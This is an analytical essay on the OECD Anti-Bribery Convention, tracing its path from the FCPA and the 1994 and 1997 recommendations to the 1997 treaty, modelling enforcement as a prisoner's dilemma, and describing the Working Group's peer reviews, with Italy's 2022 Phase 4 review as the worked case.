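# The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and its peer reviews: from recommendation to treaty, and what they suggest for agreements on AI

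## Why states tolerate bribery by their own exporters

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is a treaty under which 46 states have agreed to make it a crime for their own companies and citizens to bribe the officials of other countries. Governments negotiated it within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose 38 members are mostly rich market economies, and signed it on 17 December 1997. Since 1999, officials of the parties, meeting as the OECD Working Group on Bribery, have examined one another's laws and prosecutions and published the results. The Working Group's members are the 46 parties and, since December 2025, Ukraine. They account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90% of outgoing foreign direct investment, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Enforcement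 has been very uneven. By the end of 2024 the parties had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, but sixteen parties had never reported a sanction of any kind.

A government that signs such a treaty and then does not enforce it may be following its incentives, without being careless or corrupt.

### What counts as foreign bribery

Suppose a construction company from one country wants to build a hospital for the health ministry of another. Its sales director sends money through a consultant to the deputy minister's brother, and the ministry picks the company's bid. This is foreign bribery, which means offering, promising or giving an advantage to another country's public official to win or keep international business. Article 1 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) covers the payment even though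 it went through an intermediary to a relative, and it would also have covered a promise of money. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997), the official notes that the negotiators adopted with the treaty, rule out the defences that the company's bid was the best anyway or that everyone in that country pays bribes. They exempt small "facilitation" payments, such as one to get a clerk to issue a routine permit, and any advantage that the written law of the official's country allows.

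Real cases look much like the invented one. Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet, pleaded guilty in Oklahoma to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America to win repair and overhaul work. The US Department of Justice announced the plea on 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). BizJet had agreed to pay an $11.8 million penalty more than fourteen years earlier, in March 2012.

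The Convention covers only those who pay bribes, not the officials who take them. Lawyers in some countries call the payer's offence "active" bribery and the official's "passive". According to the OECD notes, the drafters avoided the term "active" because the official has often pressured the payer. Because the Convention targets the payer, the duty to prosecute falls, awkwardly, on the state whose company won the contract.

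### What a government gains and loses by looking away

When a company wins a contract by bribing a foreign official, its home country gains profits and jobs, while most of the harm stays abroad. People there end up with "unneeded, overpriced and bad quality products and services", according to Transparency International's *Turning a blind eye to bribing foreign officials*. In her 2014 article *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, the law professor Rachel Brewster contrasts this with bribery at home. When a country's own officials take bribes, its own economy suffers, and the resulting pressure led Western governments to ban the practice. Bribes paid abroad do little direct damage at home and may win orders, so some governments let companies deduct them from their taxable income, and embassy staff sometimes helped with the bribery. Brewster also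 repeats an example from the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo, in which a politician argued that his country's firms needed to bribe to compete with more efficient American ones.

Tolerating bribery still has drawbacks for exporting states. Transparency International, a campaigning organisation, says bribery distorts markets in the payer's own country and makes companies less competitive, because they can buy their orders. Its later *Exporting Corruption* (2022) adds instability and a worse environment for trade and investment. A joint ban would also bring exporting states some benefits. Brewster lists faster growth in their customers' economies, less political trouble spilling over borders and better access to foreign markets.

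But these gains come slowly, and everybody shares them. If a foreign ministry stops taking bribes, companies from states that never prosecuted anyone can bid there on the same terms as the rest. Brewster adds that corruption tends to persist under outside pressure until a whole system tips into a new equilibrium, so the first states to enforce may see very little benefit.

Davis (2002), in *Self-Interest and Altruism in the Deterrence of Transnational Bribery*, argues that a ban on bribing foreign officials can help a country's nationals obtain those officials' services on better terms, which gives even a selfish government a reason to adopt one. The same government may then enforce the ban only where doing so suits its economic interests, so passing a law is weak evidence that a state has given anything up.

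### A contract worth 100

Brewster and Tarullo both describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating although both would be better off if neither cheated. In an invented example, firms from two states, A and B, compete for a contract worth 100, and a bribe costs 20. Each government either enforces the ban, so that its firm does not bribe, or tolerates bribery, so that its firm does. The firms are equally good, so if neither bribes, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If both bribe, the chances are still even, but each firm has spent 20 whether it wins or loses, which leaves 30. If only one bribes, it is certain to win and clears 80, while its rival gets nothing.

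| | B enforces | B tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 80 |
| **A tolerates** | A 80, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

If B enforces, A gets 80 by tolerating bribery and 50 by enforcing. If B tolerates bribery, A gets 30 by tolerating it too and nothing by enforcing. A is therefore better off by 30 if it tolerates bribery, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both tolerate bribery and get 30 each, whereas if both enforced, they would get 50 each and the officials would not get the other 40.

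Tolerating bribery has an advantage of 30 in both columns, so a penalty of more than 30 on any state that tolerates it would make enforcement the better policy whatever the other state does. A penalty of 25 would not change the choice. The result is the same whether the penalty is a fine from a foreign court, lost investment or a scandal at home.

Repetition can also sustain enforcement. Suppose the same two states compete for one contract after another, and each enforces until the other lapses, then tolerates bribery permanently. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next contract relative to the present one. Steady enforcement is worth 50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² + …, or 50/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets 80 on the first contract and 30 on each later one, which is worth 80 + 30*d*/(1 − *d*). Enforcement is at least as good when 50 ≥ 80 − 50*d*, so *d* must be 0.6 or more.

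The required weight of 0.6 applies per contract, not per year. A government that values each year at 95% of the year before would easily meet it if contracts came annually. If they came once a decade, as very large defence or infrastructure orders may, its weight on the next contract would be just under 0.6 and cooperation would fail.

The example leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make cooperation look easier than it is. It assumes that each state immediately sees what the other has done. In practice, as Brewster points out, governments can read one another's statutes but cannot tell whether police elsewhere have ignored a well-connected exporter for political reasons. If a lapse stays hidden through two contracts, the weight needed for cooperation rises from 0.6 to about 0.77. If it stays hidden through five, the weight rises to about 0.90.

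Retaliation is also weaker in practice than in the table. With only two bidders, A's takings fall from 80 to 30 when B lets its own firm bribe. Brewster thinks that a lax state suffers no material injury when another state relaxes its enforcement in reply. That seems too strong for an industry with two dominant sellers, but it is probably close to the truth among forty-odd exporting countries, because the reply would mostly harm countries other than the lax one. States could retaliate by other means, such as withdrawing trade preferences, but without a clear standard for what counts as a breach, the state that punishes may look like the one breaking the rules. Reciprocity can also weaken enforcement, when governments that suspect their partners of slacking lower their own efforts to match.

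The table also treats firms as extensions of their governments. In practice, a company may refuse to bribe even if nobody at home would stop it, or bribe despite the law and hope not to be caught. It may also fear prosecution abroad. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), the first law to make foreign bribery a crime, now extends to foreign companies with shares listed on American exchanges. Some competitors also come from states outside the agreement. If one of them bribes, two enforcing states may have no business left to split. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) find that firms from countries outside the Convention bribed more as enforcement held back their rivals.

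### Promises, laws and prosecutions

A government can commit itself against foreign bribery through an OECD recommendation or, more firmly, through a treaty. A treaty legally binds its parties, whereas a recommendation is a text adopted by the OECD's Council that states should do their best to follow. In the May 1997 version of the *Recommendation of the Council on Combating Bribery in International Business Transactions*, the Council wrote that members "should criminalise" foreign bribery and decided to open negotiations on a convention for that purpose. The two texts use nearly the same words on the independence of prosecutors, except that considerations of national economic interest "should not" influence them under the Recommendation and "shall not" under Article 5 of the Convention. The call for governments to give prosecutors adequate resources stayed in the Recommendation, and none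 of the Convention's seventeen articles sets a penalty for a government that fails to comply. Signing the Convention therefore does not by itself change any number in the table, though it gives other states firmer ground for calling a lapse a breach.

Implementation means passing the laws and setting up the bodies that the Convention requires, while enforcement means investigating and punishing actual bribery. Belgium shows how wide the gap between them can be. After its 2013 review it gave prosecutors more time to bring cases, widened the liability of companies and introduced protections for whistleblowers, but by the next review its courts had convicted only five individuals and no company had faced sanctions, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*. Denler (2023), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*,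 finds the same pattern across the membership: every party has passed legislation, but only a small handful enforce it. Brewster argues that the prisoner's dilemma survived the signing of the treaty and moved to enforcement, where cheating is harder to see. Enforcement has since spread somewhat. Brewster counted thirteen states with a conviction by the end of 2012, and thirty had reported some sanction by the end of 2024, although the later figure also includes civil and administrative penalties. Such counts are an imperfect guide, because a country may have no cases either because its exporters are honest or because its police never look. Many New Zealand officials believed that their country's companies did not bribe, a view that the Working Group called outdated in 2013.

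Peer review is supposed to narrow this gap. *Peer Review*, a paper by Pagani for the OECD, defines it as the systematic examination of a state's performance by other states, with the aim of helping it improve its policies and meet agreed standards. It could work through information, since regular reports show each government whether the others are enforcing and expose lapses sooner. It could also work through pressure, since criticism from fellow officials, or from voters, journalists and investors who read the published report, may give a government a reason not to tolerate bribery. Or officials may learn from one another how to trace a payment or fix a faulty law, which helps where a government is willing to enforce but does not know how. Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, regards pressure as the more robust technique. Comley (2019), in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*,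 is more sceptical, and argues that peer pressure rarely works unless a country can be convinced that the policy is in its own interest. That condition is hard to meet for foreign bribery, because a government has to weigh a contract it can have now against slow losses that it shares with every other exporter.

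## From the 1994 Recommendation to the 1997 Convention

In December 1977 the United States made foreign bribery a crime for its own companies while their competitors' governments went on tolerating it. This put the United States in the worst position in that game. American exporters soon wanted the law either weakened or copied abroad. The effort to have other countries copy it failed once, then led to the Convention twenty years after the law was passed.

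### The American law and its critics

The FCPA grew out of the Watergate affair. A special prosecutor looking into dubious contributions to President Nixon's re-election campaign helped expose secret payments by American companies to foreign officials. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, offered an amnesty to companies that disclosed past payments and set up internal controls, and more than 400 came forward. President Ford's administration proposed a law requiring companies to disclose such bribes, but Congress did not pass it. Under President Carter, Congress made the bribes a crime.

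Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor who chaired the Working Group when it drafted the Convention, tells this history in his introduction to Pieth, Low and Bonucci's *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (2014), a legal commentary. He sees rather little idealism in it. Lockheed's payments to Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, had embarrassed American diplomacy, and legislators feared that honest companies would lower their standards to keep up with the rest. Pieth also repeats an uncorroborated defence industry story that lobbyists in Washington worried about arms makers bribing their way into the Middle East. He thinks the US government mainly wanted to stop companies from interfering with its foreign policy.

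The United States then backed a treaty at the United Nations, but the talks broke down in 1979 over North-South and East-West differences. American companies were left bound by a law that their rivals did not have to follow. The US Department of Commerce published estimates of the business they lost. Its figures for the 1990s were 100 cases worth $45 billion before 1994 and another 239 worth $108 billion from 1994 to 1998. The department relied on complaints from the losing companies and often on unnamed intelligence sources, so the figures are better evidence of how exporters felt than of what bribery cost them.

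In 1988 Congress gave the exporters some of what they wanted. It made companies harder to convict for bribes their agents paid, and it widened the exceptions for small facilitation payments and for payments that were lawful where they were made. Both exceptions later reappeared in the official notes to the Convention. The same act required the President to seek an agreement with America's main competitors, so in 1989 the US government asked the OECD to start work. The US government distrusted the UN. The world trade system was another possibility, but the OECD brought together the big exporting nations and already used peer review.

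### Soft law, 1989 to 1996

The OECD's Ad Hoc Group on Illicit Payments began slowly. Governments, including the American one, sent fairly junior delegates, and the OECD Council renewed the group's cautious mandate a year at a time, first for a comparison of national laws and then for feasibility studies. No campaigning organisation supported the work, and businesses took little interest. Pieth suspects that the George H. W. Bush administration would have accepted a refusal from competitors such as Japan, if only as a reason to weaken or abolish the FCPA.

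Work at the OECD sped up in 1993, when Warren Christopher became President Clinton's Secretary of State. Christopher had helped to draft the FCPA under Carter and pushed hard for an OECD text. By then American companies had less hope of escaping the law at home, since the Justice Department had brought a case against Goodyear in 1989 and would bring others against General Electric and Lockheed. The delegates settled on a recommendation, which they expected to be the quickest way to align their countries' different legal systems.

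The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 27 May 1994. Members were to take effective measures against the bribery of foreign officials, examine their laws on crime, tax, accounting, banking and public contracts, and take "concrete and meaningful steps", in keeping with their own legal principles. Governments did not have to make foreign bribery a crime and faced no deadline, and setting up a committee to look into the matter could count as a step. *Implementation of the Recommendation on Bribery in International Business Transactions* (1996), an OECD progress report to ministers, found that most participating countries had set up such committees and that many were still considering changes to their laws.

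The one firm instruction in the 1994 text, that the OECD's investment committee regularly review what members had done, kept the subject on the agenda. The ad hoc group, now renamed the Working Group on Bribery, surveyed national laws and found that more of them might already cover foreign bribery than anyone had realised, including general bribery laws in Canada, Greece, Hungary, New Zealand, Sweden and Turkey. In February 1996 it met prosecutors who handled corruption cases. They strengthened the delegates' conviction that members should make foreign bribery a crime, partly because many states help a foreign investigator only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. A country that had not banned foreign bribery could therefore hold up cases elsewhere as well as at home.

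Tax was the easier target. On 11 April 1996 the Council recommended that members which still let companies deduct bribes from taxable income "re-examine such treatment with the intention of denying this deductibility". *Anticorruption Activities in the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development*, a US government paper of early 1999, reported that ten OECD countries still allowed the deduction nearly three years later, and that nine of them had begun to change their laws. It predicted that the deduction would disappear once governments had made the bribe itself a crime to comply with the Convention. In this case the treaty seems to have pushed governments to carry out the recommendation.

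In May 1996 the OECD countries' ministers committed to making foreign bribery a crime and asked for proposals by the following spring, according to FindLaw's *Bribery in International Business Transactions*, but they had not agreed on how to criminalize it.

### A treaty or coordinated national laws

The Working Group had discussed three options that April. The Council could recommend that members ban foreign bribery and leave the details to them, it could add guidance on what the laws should contain, or governments could negotiate a treaty. Several delegates thought a recommendation without guidance would be too weak to be effective or fair. Some thought only a treaty would be enough, while others would accept a recommendation if the OECD followed it up. The OECD report described the fear behind the argument, that a country might suffer "a prejudice to its business interests because it has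 acted more expeditiously" than others.

In the final round of talks on a revised recommendation, France and Germany led the countries that wanted a treaty. They submitted a draft that borrowed heavily from recent European texts. Germany proposed negotiating it at the UN, and France proposed the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States preferred coordinated national laws, the approach the Working Group had followed since 1993.

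Pieth calls the debates "heated" but deliberately leaves out the private bargaining, so some of the motives have to be inferred. American officials had good reason to suspect a delaying tactic. UN talks on the subject had already failed once, the WTO had well over a hundred members, and any treaty would still need ratification by one parliament after another. A government that wanted its exporters to keep bribing for another five years could have made the same proposal. But the stated French and German position was also reasonable, because the United States already had its law, and under a recommendation every other government could wait to see who acted next.

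The two camps also disagreed about whom the rule should protect. France and Germany wanted a traditional treaty, in which the parties owe obligations to one another. The Working Group favoured what Pieth calls "collective unilateralism", in which each state bans bribery by its own companies everywhere, including bribery of officials from countries outside the agreement. The difference mattered because many of the officials exporters bribed worked for governments outside the OECD.

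The compromise came on 23 May 1997 in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Combating Bribery in International Business Transactions* (1997). It recommended that members put bills before their parliaments by 1 April 1998 and seek to have them enacted by the end of that year. The Council also decided to open negotiations on a treaty, to be ready for signature by the end of 1997 and in force twelve months later. This gave supporters their treaty and sceptics a timetable, with a date for national bills that would still stand if the treaty talks dragged on. The talks also stayed at the OECD, and the ban covered officials of every country.

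France, Germany, Italy, the United States and the OECD's staff contributed to a first draft that summer. Delegates refined it at an informal meeting in Lugano in August and finished it at two negotiating conferences in October and November. They adopted the text on 21 November, and ministers signed it in Paris on 17 December.

Signing did not yet bind anyone. Under Article 15, the Convention would take effect sixty days after five of the ten largest OECD exporters had ratified it, provided those five accounted for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports. The export figures in the Convention's annex and the dates on which governments deposited their ratifications show how the condition was met (the running totals come from the unrounded figures).

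| Exporter | Ratification deposited | Share of the ten's exports | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13 October 1998 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Germany | 10 November 1998 | 17.5% | 32.0% |
| United States | 8 December 1998 | 19.7% | 51.7% |
| United Kingdom | 14 December 1998 | 8.3% | 60.0% |
| Canada | 17 December 1998 | 6.3% | 66.3% |

Britain's ratification brought the total just past 60%, but it was only the fourth of the five required. Canada supplied the fifth exactly a year after the signing, and the Convention entered into force on 15 February 1999, about six weeks behind schedule.

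The condition addressed the fear of moving first, because the treaty could not bind a large exporter until it bound several of its main rivals too. It also made the treaty hard to block. The United States and Germany together had 37% of the exports, so the other eight could have brought the treaty into force without them. Blocking it would have taken at least three exporters acting together, and even then a fallback clause allowed any two states that had ratified to start without the rest after the end of 1998.

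But Article 15 counted ratifications, and a country could ratify before passing the law the Convention required. The United Kingdom was among the first five, yet Pieth dates its implementing legislation to February 2002. France, which had demanded a binding text, ratified only in July 2000. That fits the American suspicion, but a slow parliamentary calendar could also explain the delay, and Germany ratified before the United States did.

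### What the parties promised

The Convention bases its offence on the 1994 text, but Article 1 does not require a breach of duty. The 1994 definition covered payments made "in violation of the official's legal duties", so a prosecutor in Paris might have had to establish what the law of the official's country required. Article 1 also defines a foreign official, which the earlier text did not. The definition includes judges, legislators, managers of public enterprises and staff of international organisations.

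Article 2 obliges each party to make companies liable, "in accordance with its legal principles". The qualification was there because under many countries' laws a company could not commit a crime. Under Article 3 such a country may use civil or administrative sanctions instead, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive and include fines. Individuals must face criminal penalties comparable to those for bribing the country's own officials, including enough prison time to make extradition possible. States must also be able to seize the bribe and the profits it brought, or impose a fine with a similar effect. Other articles forbid secret accounts kept for bribery and bar a party from using bank secrecy as a reason to refuse help to another party's investigators.

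Article 5 is meant to stop governments from passing a law against bribery and then protecting the exporters who break it. Each country keeps its own rules on when to prosecute, so a prosecutor may still drop a case for lack of evidence. But "national economic interest, the potential effect upon relations with another State" and the identity of those involved may not influence the decision. The May 1997 text mentioned only the identity of the victim. The treaty's wording also covers the company under investigation, which may be a large employer or the state's main arms supplier. The United Kingdom later tested how far the article could constrain such decisions.

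Article 12 obliges the parties to cooperate in "systematic follow-up" by the Working Group and to pay for it. They therefore have a legal duty to take part in reviews, although the resulting recommendations do not bind them.

The negotiators had six months, too little time to merge the criminal law of more than thirty countries. They relied instead on functional equivalence, the rule that parties' laws must have comparable effects but need not be identical. Pieth, who suggested the idea, borrowed it from comparative law. Under this rule, the Working Group accepted Japan's decision to put the offence in its law on unfair competition, on condition that ordinary prosecutors and judges handled the cases. It also accepted American and Korean fines in place of confiscation.

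This flexibility made the treaty easier to join, but it also made breaches harder to identify. The Convention provides no court to decide whether a fine in South Korea has the same effect as a confiscation order in Italy, so the Working Group had to make those judgments. This gave its reviewers more influence than Article 12 alone suggests.

### Why exporting states agreed

After 1977 America's competitors were roughly in the position of the state in the invented contract that gets 80 because only its rival enforces the ban. On the face of it, they agreed to give up that advantage.

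Abbott and Snidal (2002), in *Values and Interests*, argue that self-interest explains many of the steps towards the treaty but not all of them. They explain the turning points in the Convention's development with a model in which some actors are moved by material interests and others by moral values, each with their own strategies. The history fits this loosely. American exporters wanted equal conditions, Transparency International wanted less corruption, and the Clinton administration could serve both. However, Pieth lists their article among the works that he says get the years 1989 to 1994 wrong, which he blames on poor access to documents. He does not specify the errors, and he was writing about a committee he had led. The model's breadth is a bigger problem, since a theory that allows for both motives can fit almost any negotiation.

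The timing supports American pressure as an explanation. The work began at Washington's request, slowed while Washington was lukewarm and sped up under Christopher. But American pressure cannot explain why the result was a treaty, which France and Germany had demanded. They may have come to regret that demand, since Brewster (2017) argues that the treaty's binding force made it legitimate for American prosecutors to pursue foreign companies alongside domestic ones.

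Scandals probably made resistance harder to sustain. Pieth links the change in public attitudes to the end of the Cold War, when voters in Italy, Germany, France and Belgium no longer had to excuse corrupt politicians as a bulwark against the Soviet Union. This plausibly explains why the subject became respectable after 1990, but not the particular steps of 1996 and 1997. According to Pieth, Transparency International took up its work on corruption shortly after the 1994 Recommendation, so it can hardly have caused that text. In the final stage it drafted a letter in favour of action, signed by the heads of large international companies, which Pieth considers instrumental in winning over sceptics.

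A less flattering explanation is that governments may have expected to sign the treaty and then leave their exporters alone. A government that did so would keep most of the 80, and it could satisfy Washington and its own newspapers by passing a statute.

What happened at the WTO gives this explanation some support. A WTO rule would have come with a dispute procedure that can authorise trade retaliation, which is much closer to the penalty needed in the game. France favoured that forum, and Mickey Kantor, a trade negotiator in the Clinton administration, had also suggested it, but the WTO took no action on bribery. An American proposal for open procedures in government purchasing also produced nothing in its first years. Abbott (2001), in *Rule-Making in the WTO*, attributes much of this lack of progress to the political incentives of the main governments, though he thinks the WTO's structure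 and way of negotiating also played significant roles. However, speed may have mattered as much as fear of sanctions, because some thirty governments were already halfway through a text and had little reason to start again with a hundred more.

### What the non-binding stage contributed

Most of the treaty's content came from the earlier soft law. The Revised Recommendation carried an annex of "agreed common elements", and the Convention follows it closely on the offence, jurisdiction, penalties and the independence of prosecutors. This is the main reason the treaty could be finished in six months. In the earlier discussions, governments had also found the faults in the 1994 definition while they were still easy to correct, and several had learned that their laws needed less change than they feared. Peer review came from soft law too. The 1994 Recommendation provided for regular reviews,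 and the 1997 revision had the Working Group examine each member in turn. Governments already knew the system when Article 12 of the Convention made it compulsory.

Pieth believes that the first Recommendation mattered most because it gave people confidence that they could do something about bribery. He may be right, but we can't test what would have happened without it, and the nearest comparisons conflict. In the 1970s the UN went straight to negotiating a treaty and failed, but it faced the Cold War and a far more divided membership. The Organization of American States adopted its Inter-American Convention against Corruption, which also covers the bribery of foreign officials, on 29 March 1996, when the OECD had only a recommendation. A long non-binding stage was therefore not necessary to get signatures. It may have been necessary to get a treaty with regular reviews that the largest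 exporters would accept, but one success is weak evidence for that.

### Later recommendations and new members

After concluding the treaty, governments returned to soft law. By 2009, ten years of reviews had produced detailed views on what the Convention's short articles required, and the Working Group wanted to put them in writing. Under Article 16, an amendment would normally have needed ratification by each of the 38 countries that were then parties. The group chose a new recommendation instead, and the Council adopted it on 26 November 2009.

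The 2009 Recommendation's most important addition was a minimum standard for company liability. The Convention had asked only for dissuasive sanctions. Under the new standard, a state could hold a company liable without proof of fault, or for failing to supervise its staff and run an adequate compliance programme, and the company could not avoid liability by paying bribes through a subsidiary. The Recommendation also called small facilitation payments "corrosive" and urged governments to review their policy on them, but did not require a ban. A proposal to cover bribes between private companies failed for lack of consensus. Reviewers apply the Recommendation alongside the treaty, so they can publish criticism of a government for not meeting it, even though it is not legally binding.

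The Council updated the Recommendation again in 2021, this time to address officials who ask for bribes, whom the 1997 negotiators had deliberately left out. The United States actively supported the change, according to anticor.world's *Liability for passive bribery, waiver of compliance defence and pretrial resolutions*, and Congress was then considering a bill to make such demands a crime.

Membership grew more slowly than the body of rules. Thirty-three states signed in December 1997. The US paper of early 1999 also gives that number but lists 34 states, probably because one signed late. The list includes all 29 OECD members of the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and the Slovak Republic. Slovenia, Estonia, South Africa, Israel, Russia and Colombia had brought the total to 40 by the end of 2012. Latvia, Lithuania, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania followed. Croatia then became the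 46th member, and the OECD (2023) announced its accession in November 2023.

Recent applicants often want to join the Convention because OECD membership requires it. Ukraine applied to join the OECD in 2022, and on 23 October 2025 the Working Group invited it to accede to the Convention. Its parliament then passed a law to meet the treaty's terms, with 247 votes in favour, according to the Russian-language report *Украина унифицировала законодательство для борьбы с международным взяточничеством*. *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine completed the legal procedure to join in early December 2026, and that its foreign minister called this a milestone on the way to OECD membership. The treaty takes effect for a new party sixty days after it deposits its accession documents, so Ukraine should be bound as the 47th party from about February 2027. Indonesia,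 which asked to join in 2025, was still working on a law against foreign bribery in October 2026, according to Antara News' *Indonesia moves to criminalize foreign bribery for OECD membership* (2026).

China and India are not parties. Both were attending the Working Group as invited observers when Pieth wrote. Around that time, Rose-Ackerman (2013) was already noting the growth of investment from China and other middle-income countries outside the original anti-corruption agreements. The OECD's *Participation Plan* for the Working Group, last revised in December 2025, lists neither country as a candidate for OECD membership, so the inducement that worked on Ukraine does not apply to them.

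## How the Working Group reviews a country

Once the Convention takes effect for Ukraine, the Working Group will start by reading the country's law on foreign bribery, as it has done with new parties since 1999. Article 12 makes the reviews compulsory, so Russia still has to undergo them, although the OECD Council suspended it from the rest of the group's work in April 2022, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page.

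### Four phases, and a fifth in preparation

The group reviews every party in each phase, and the OECD (2024) describes what the phases cover. In Phase 1 the group compares a country's statutes with the Convention, working from written answers. Phase 2 adds a visit, which used to last about a week, and examines the police, prosecutors and ministries that have to apply the statutes. In Phase 3, scheduled for 2009 to 2014, the group checked whether countries had corrected the problems found in Phase 2 and looked more closely at their enforcement. Phase 4 began in March 2016. It deals mainly with detection, enforcement and the liability of companies, along with anything countries left undone after Phase 3, and its reports skip subjects that raised no problems in earlier phases.

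The group chose this order partly out of necessity. Prosecutors needed a statute before they could bring cases, and bribery cases take years, so reviewers looking at enforcement in 2000 would have had almost nothing to examine. The order probably helped politically as well. A government that had just ratified the treaty could hardly object to foreigners reading its criminal code, and it had been through two rounds of questions before enforcement became the main subject. But a state could spend much of its first decade under review earning credit for laws and institutions without prosecuting any of its own exporters.

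The Phase 4 calendar ends in 2026, and Phase 5 is still being designed. The OECD (2026) received 99 replies to a public survey on the new phase in April and May, and on 24 June the Working Group discussed the design with 48 people from business, universities and campaigning organisations. Bonucci and Daniel (2026), in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*, wrote in August that the design would be settled "over the coming months". Nicola Bonucci, a former legal director of the OECD, edited the commentary on the Convention with Pieth. He and Juliana Maia Daniel, a Brazilian lawyer, took part in the consultation. Under its present rules, the group reviews its procedures a year before a new cycle starts, so Phase 5 is unlikely to begin much before mid-2027.

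Bonucci and Daniel want Phase 5 reviews to reflect what each country is doing now. Phase 4 reviews already use questions adapted to each country. Bonucci and Daniel warn against going easier on states with a good record, because an established enforcer can cut back quickly, as the United States recently did.

### One review from start to finish

The OECD's (2023) guide to Phase 4 allows 39 weeks from the first letter to the meeting at which the Working Group adopts a report. Italy went through the process in 2022.

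Two other parties lead each review. In Italy's case they were Germany and the United States. Each party leads two reviews per cycle, and the guide recommends choosing at least one country with a similar legal system and one that took part in the previous review. Each lead country normally sends two experts, preferably including someone from law enforcement who knows corruption cases. Italian officials had to explain their record to an American team that included the heads of the two units that bring FCPA cases, at the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the OECD's *Phase 4 Evaluation of Italy* (2022).

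Peer reviewers may overlook faults that their own countries share. The guide makes OECD staff responsible for keeping reviews consistent. If the draft treats an issue more leniently or more harshly than earlier reviews did, staff must tell the whole group, especially when the examiners' own country has the same practice.

The other members first receive a letter with questions, including how well the country has cooperated with their investigators. Six weeks later the country receives a standard questionnaire, with extra questions written for it, and has eight weeks to reply. The visit follows about six weeks after that and normally lasts two to four days. Italy's took place in Milan and Rome from 4 to 8 April 2022, with some of the team joining by video because of the pandemic.

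During the visit the team meets ministries, prosecutors, judges and members of parliament, and then companies, lawyers, auditors, journalists and campaigners. The team compares their answers to find out, for example, whether two agencies really cooperate. The government must produce every official the team asks to see. It may also attend the sessions with companies and civil society, though it should not intervene in them. This rule gives little protection to a witness who is complaining about the officials in the room. Bonucci and Daniel report that in some countries people who supply information about enforcement failures face a real risk of retaliation.

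Much of the discussion is about particular cases. The examiners ask who allegedly paid whom, how far the investigation got and why it ended. They could not otherwise check compliance with Article 5, because a prosecutor who drops a case to protect an arms exporter is unlikely to have broken any statute. But a country may withhold information that its own laws protect, and the published report leaves out confidential details of open cases.

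OECD staff then write a draft, the lead examiners revise it, and the country has three weeks to comment. It can correct mistakes and say where it disagrees, but according to the guide this is not an "opportunity to rewrite the report". The other members receive the text three weeks before they meet in Paris. At the first reading they debate the substance, and then the examiners and the country's delegates withdraw to revise the text together. The second reading covers the recommendations, the press release and any extra measures against the country. At the third, the group adopts the final text.

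The Working Group adopts each report by consensus minus one, meaning that every party except the country under review must agree. That country cannot block the report but can have its objections printed in it. This removes the most obvious way to suppress criticism, though in principle one friendly government could still block the report until its wording is softened.

The group adopted Italy's report on 13 October 2022, about 27 weeks after the visit. The model timetable allows 19 weeks, not counting holidays and the group's meeting weeks. The report came out five days later with an OECD press release, *Despite notable achievements, concerning issues impede Italy's further progress* (2022). The headline reads like a compromise, unsurprisingly, since the country takes part in the sessions that draft it. Within two months, the government must also translate at least the summary, the recommendations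 and the press release and put them on an official website, so that its voters and journalists can read them.

The country then has 24 months to report in writing on what it has done about each recommendation. The lead examiners propose a grade for each (implemented, partially implemented or not implemented), and the Working Group decides and publishes the result.

### Italy's grades

The examiners praised the amount of enforcement in Italy but were concerned about the outcomes. Between 2011 and 2022 the country recorded 90 investigations and convicted 14 people and eight companies, almost all of them through *patteggiamento*, a form of settlement without a trial. Courts acquitted 27 people and five companies over the same period. The examiners attributed the acquittals partly to judges who assessed each piece of circumstantial evidence separately, even when the evidence taken together suggested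 bribery. Courts also required proof of every detail of the corrupt agreement.

Foreign officials were, in effect, criticising the reasoning of Italian courts. Seers (2022), in *Italy’s foreign-bribery acquittals show need for judicial and legislative change*, singled out the acquittals of the oil companies Shell and Eni in a case over a Nigerian oil licence. The court had acquitted them partly because they provided the money after someone else had made the corrupt agreement. Not everyone welcomed the criticism. Italy's college for judges responded with a training course, and the course summary, the Scuola Superiore della Magistratura's *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery* (2023), referred to the "alleged critical aspects" of Italian law.

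Italy received 48 recommendations in Phase 4, compared with 21 in Phase 3. By October 2024 it had fully implemented 18, partially implemented seven and not implemented 23, according to the OECD's *Italy Phase 4* (2024).

| Subject of the recommendations | Fully | Partially | Not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, detection and reporting | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Definition of the offence, and defences | 4 | 0 | 2 |
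| Penalties, confiscation and exclusion from public contracts | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Time limits for investigations and charges | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Organisation of prosecutors and courts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Money laundering and false accounting offences | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Help from other countries, and settlements | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Italy did best where a ministry could comply with a course, a circular or a website. It did nothing that satisfied the group on penalties or time limits, the subjects that matter most to a company deciding whether to bribe. The main exception is a March 2023 law protecting whistleblowers, which Italy also needed to comply with an EU directive.

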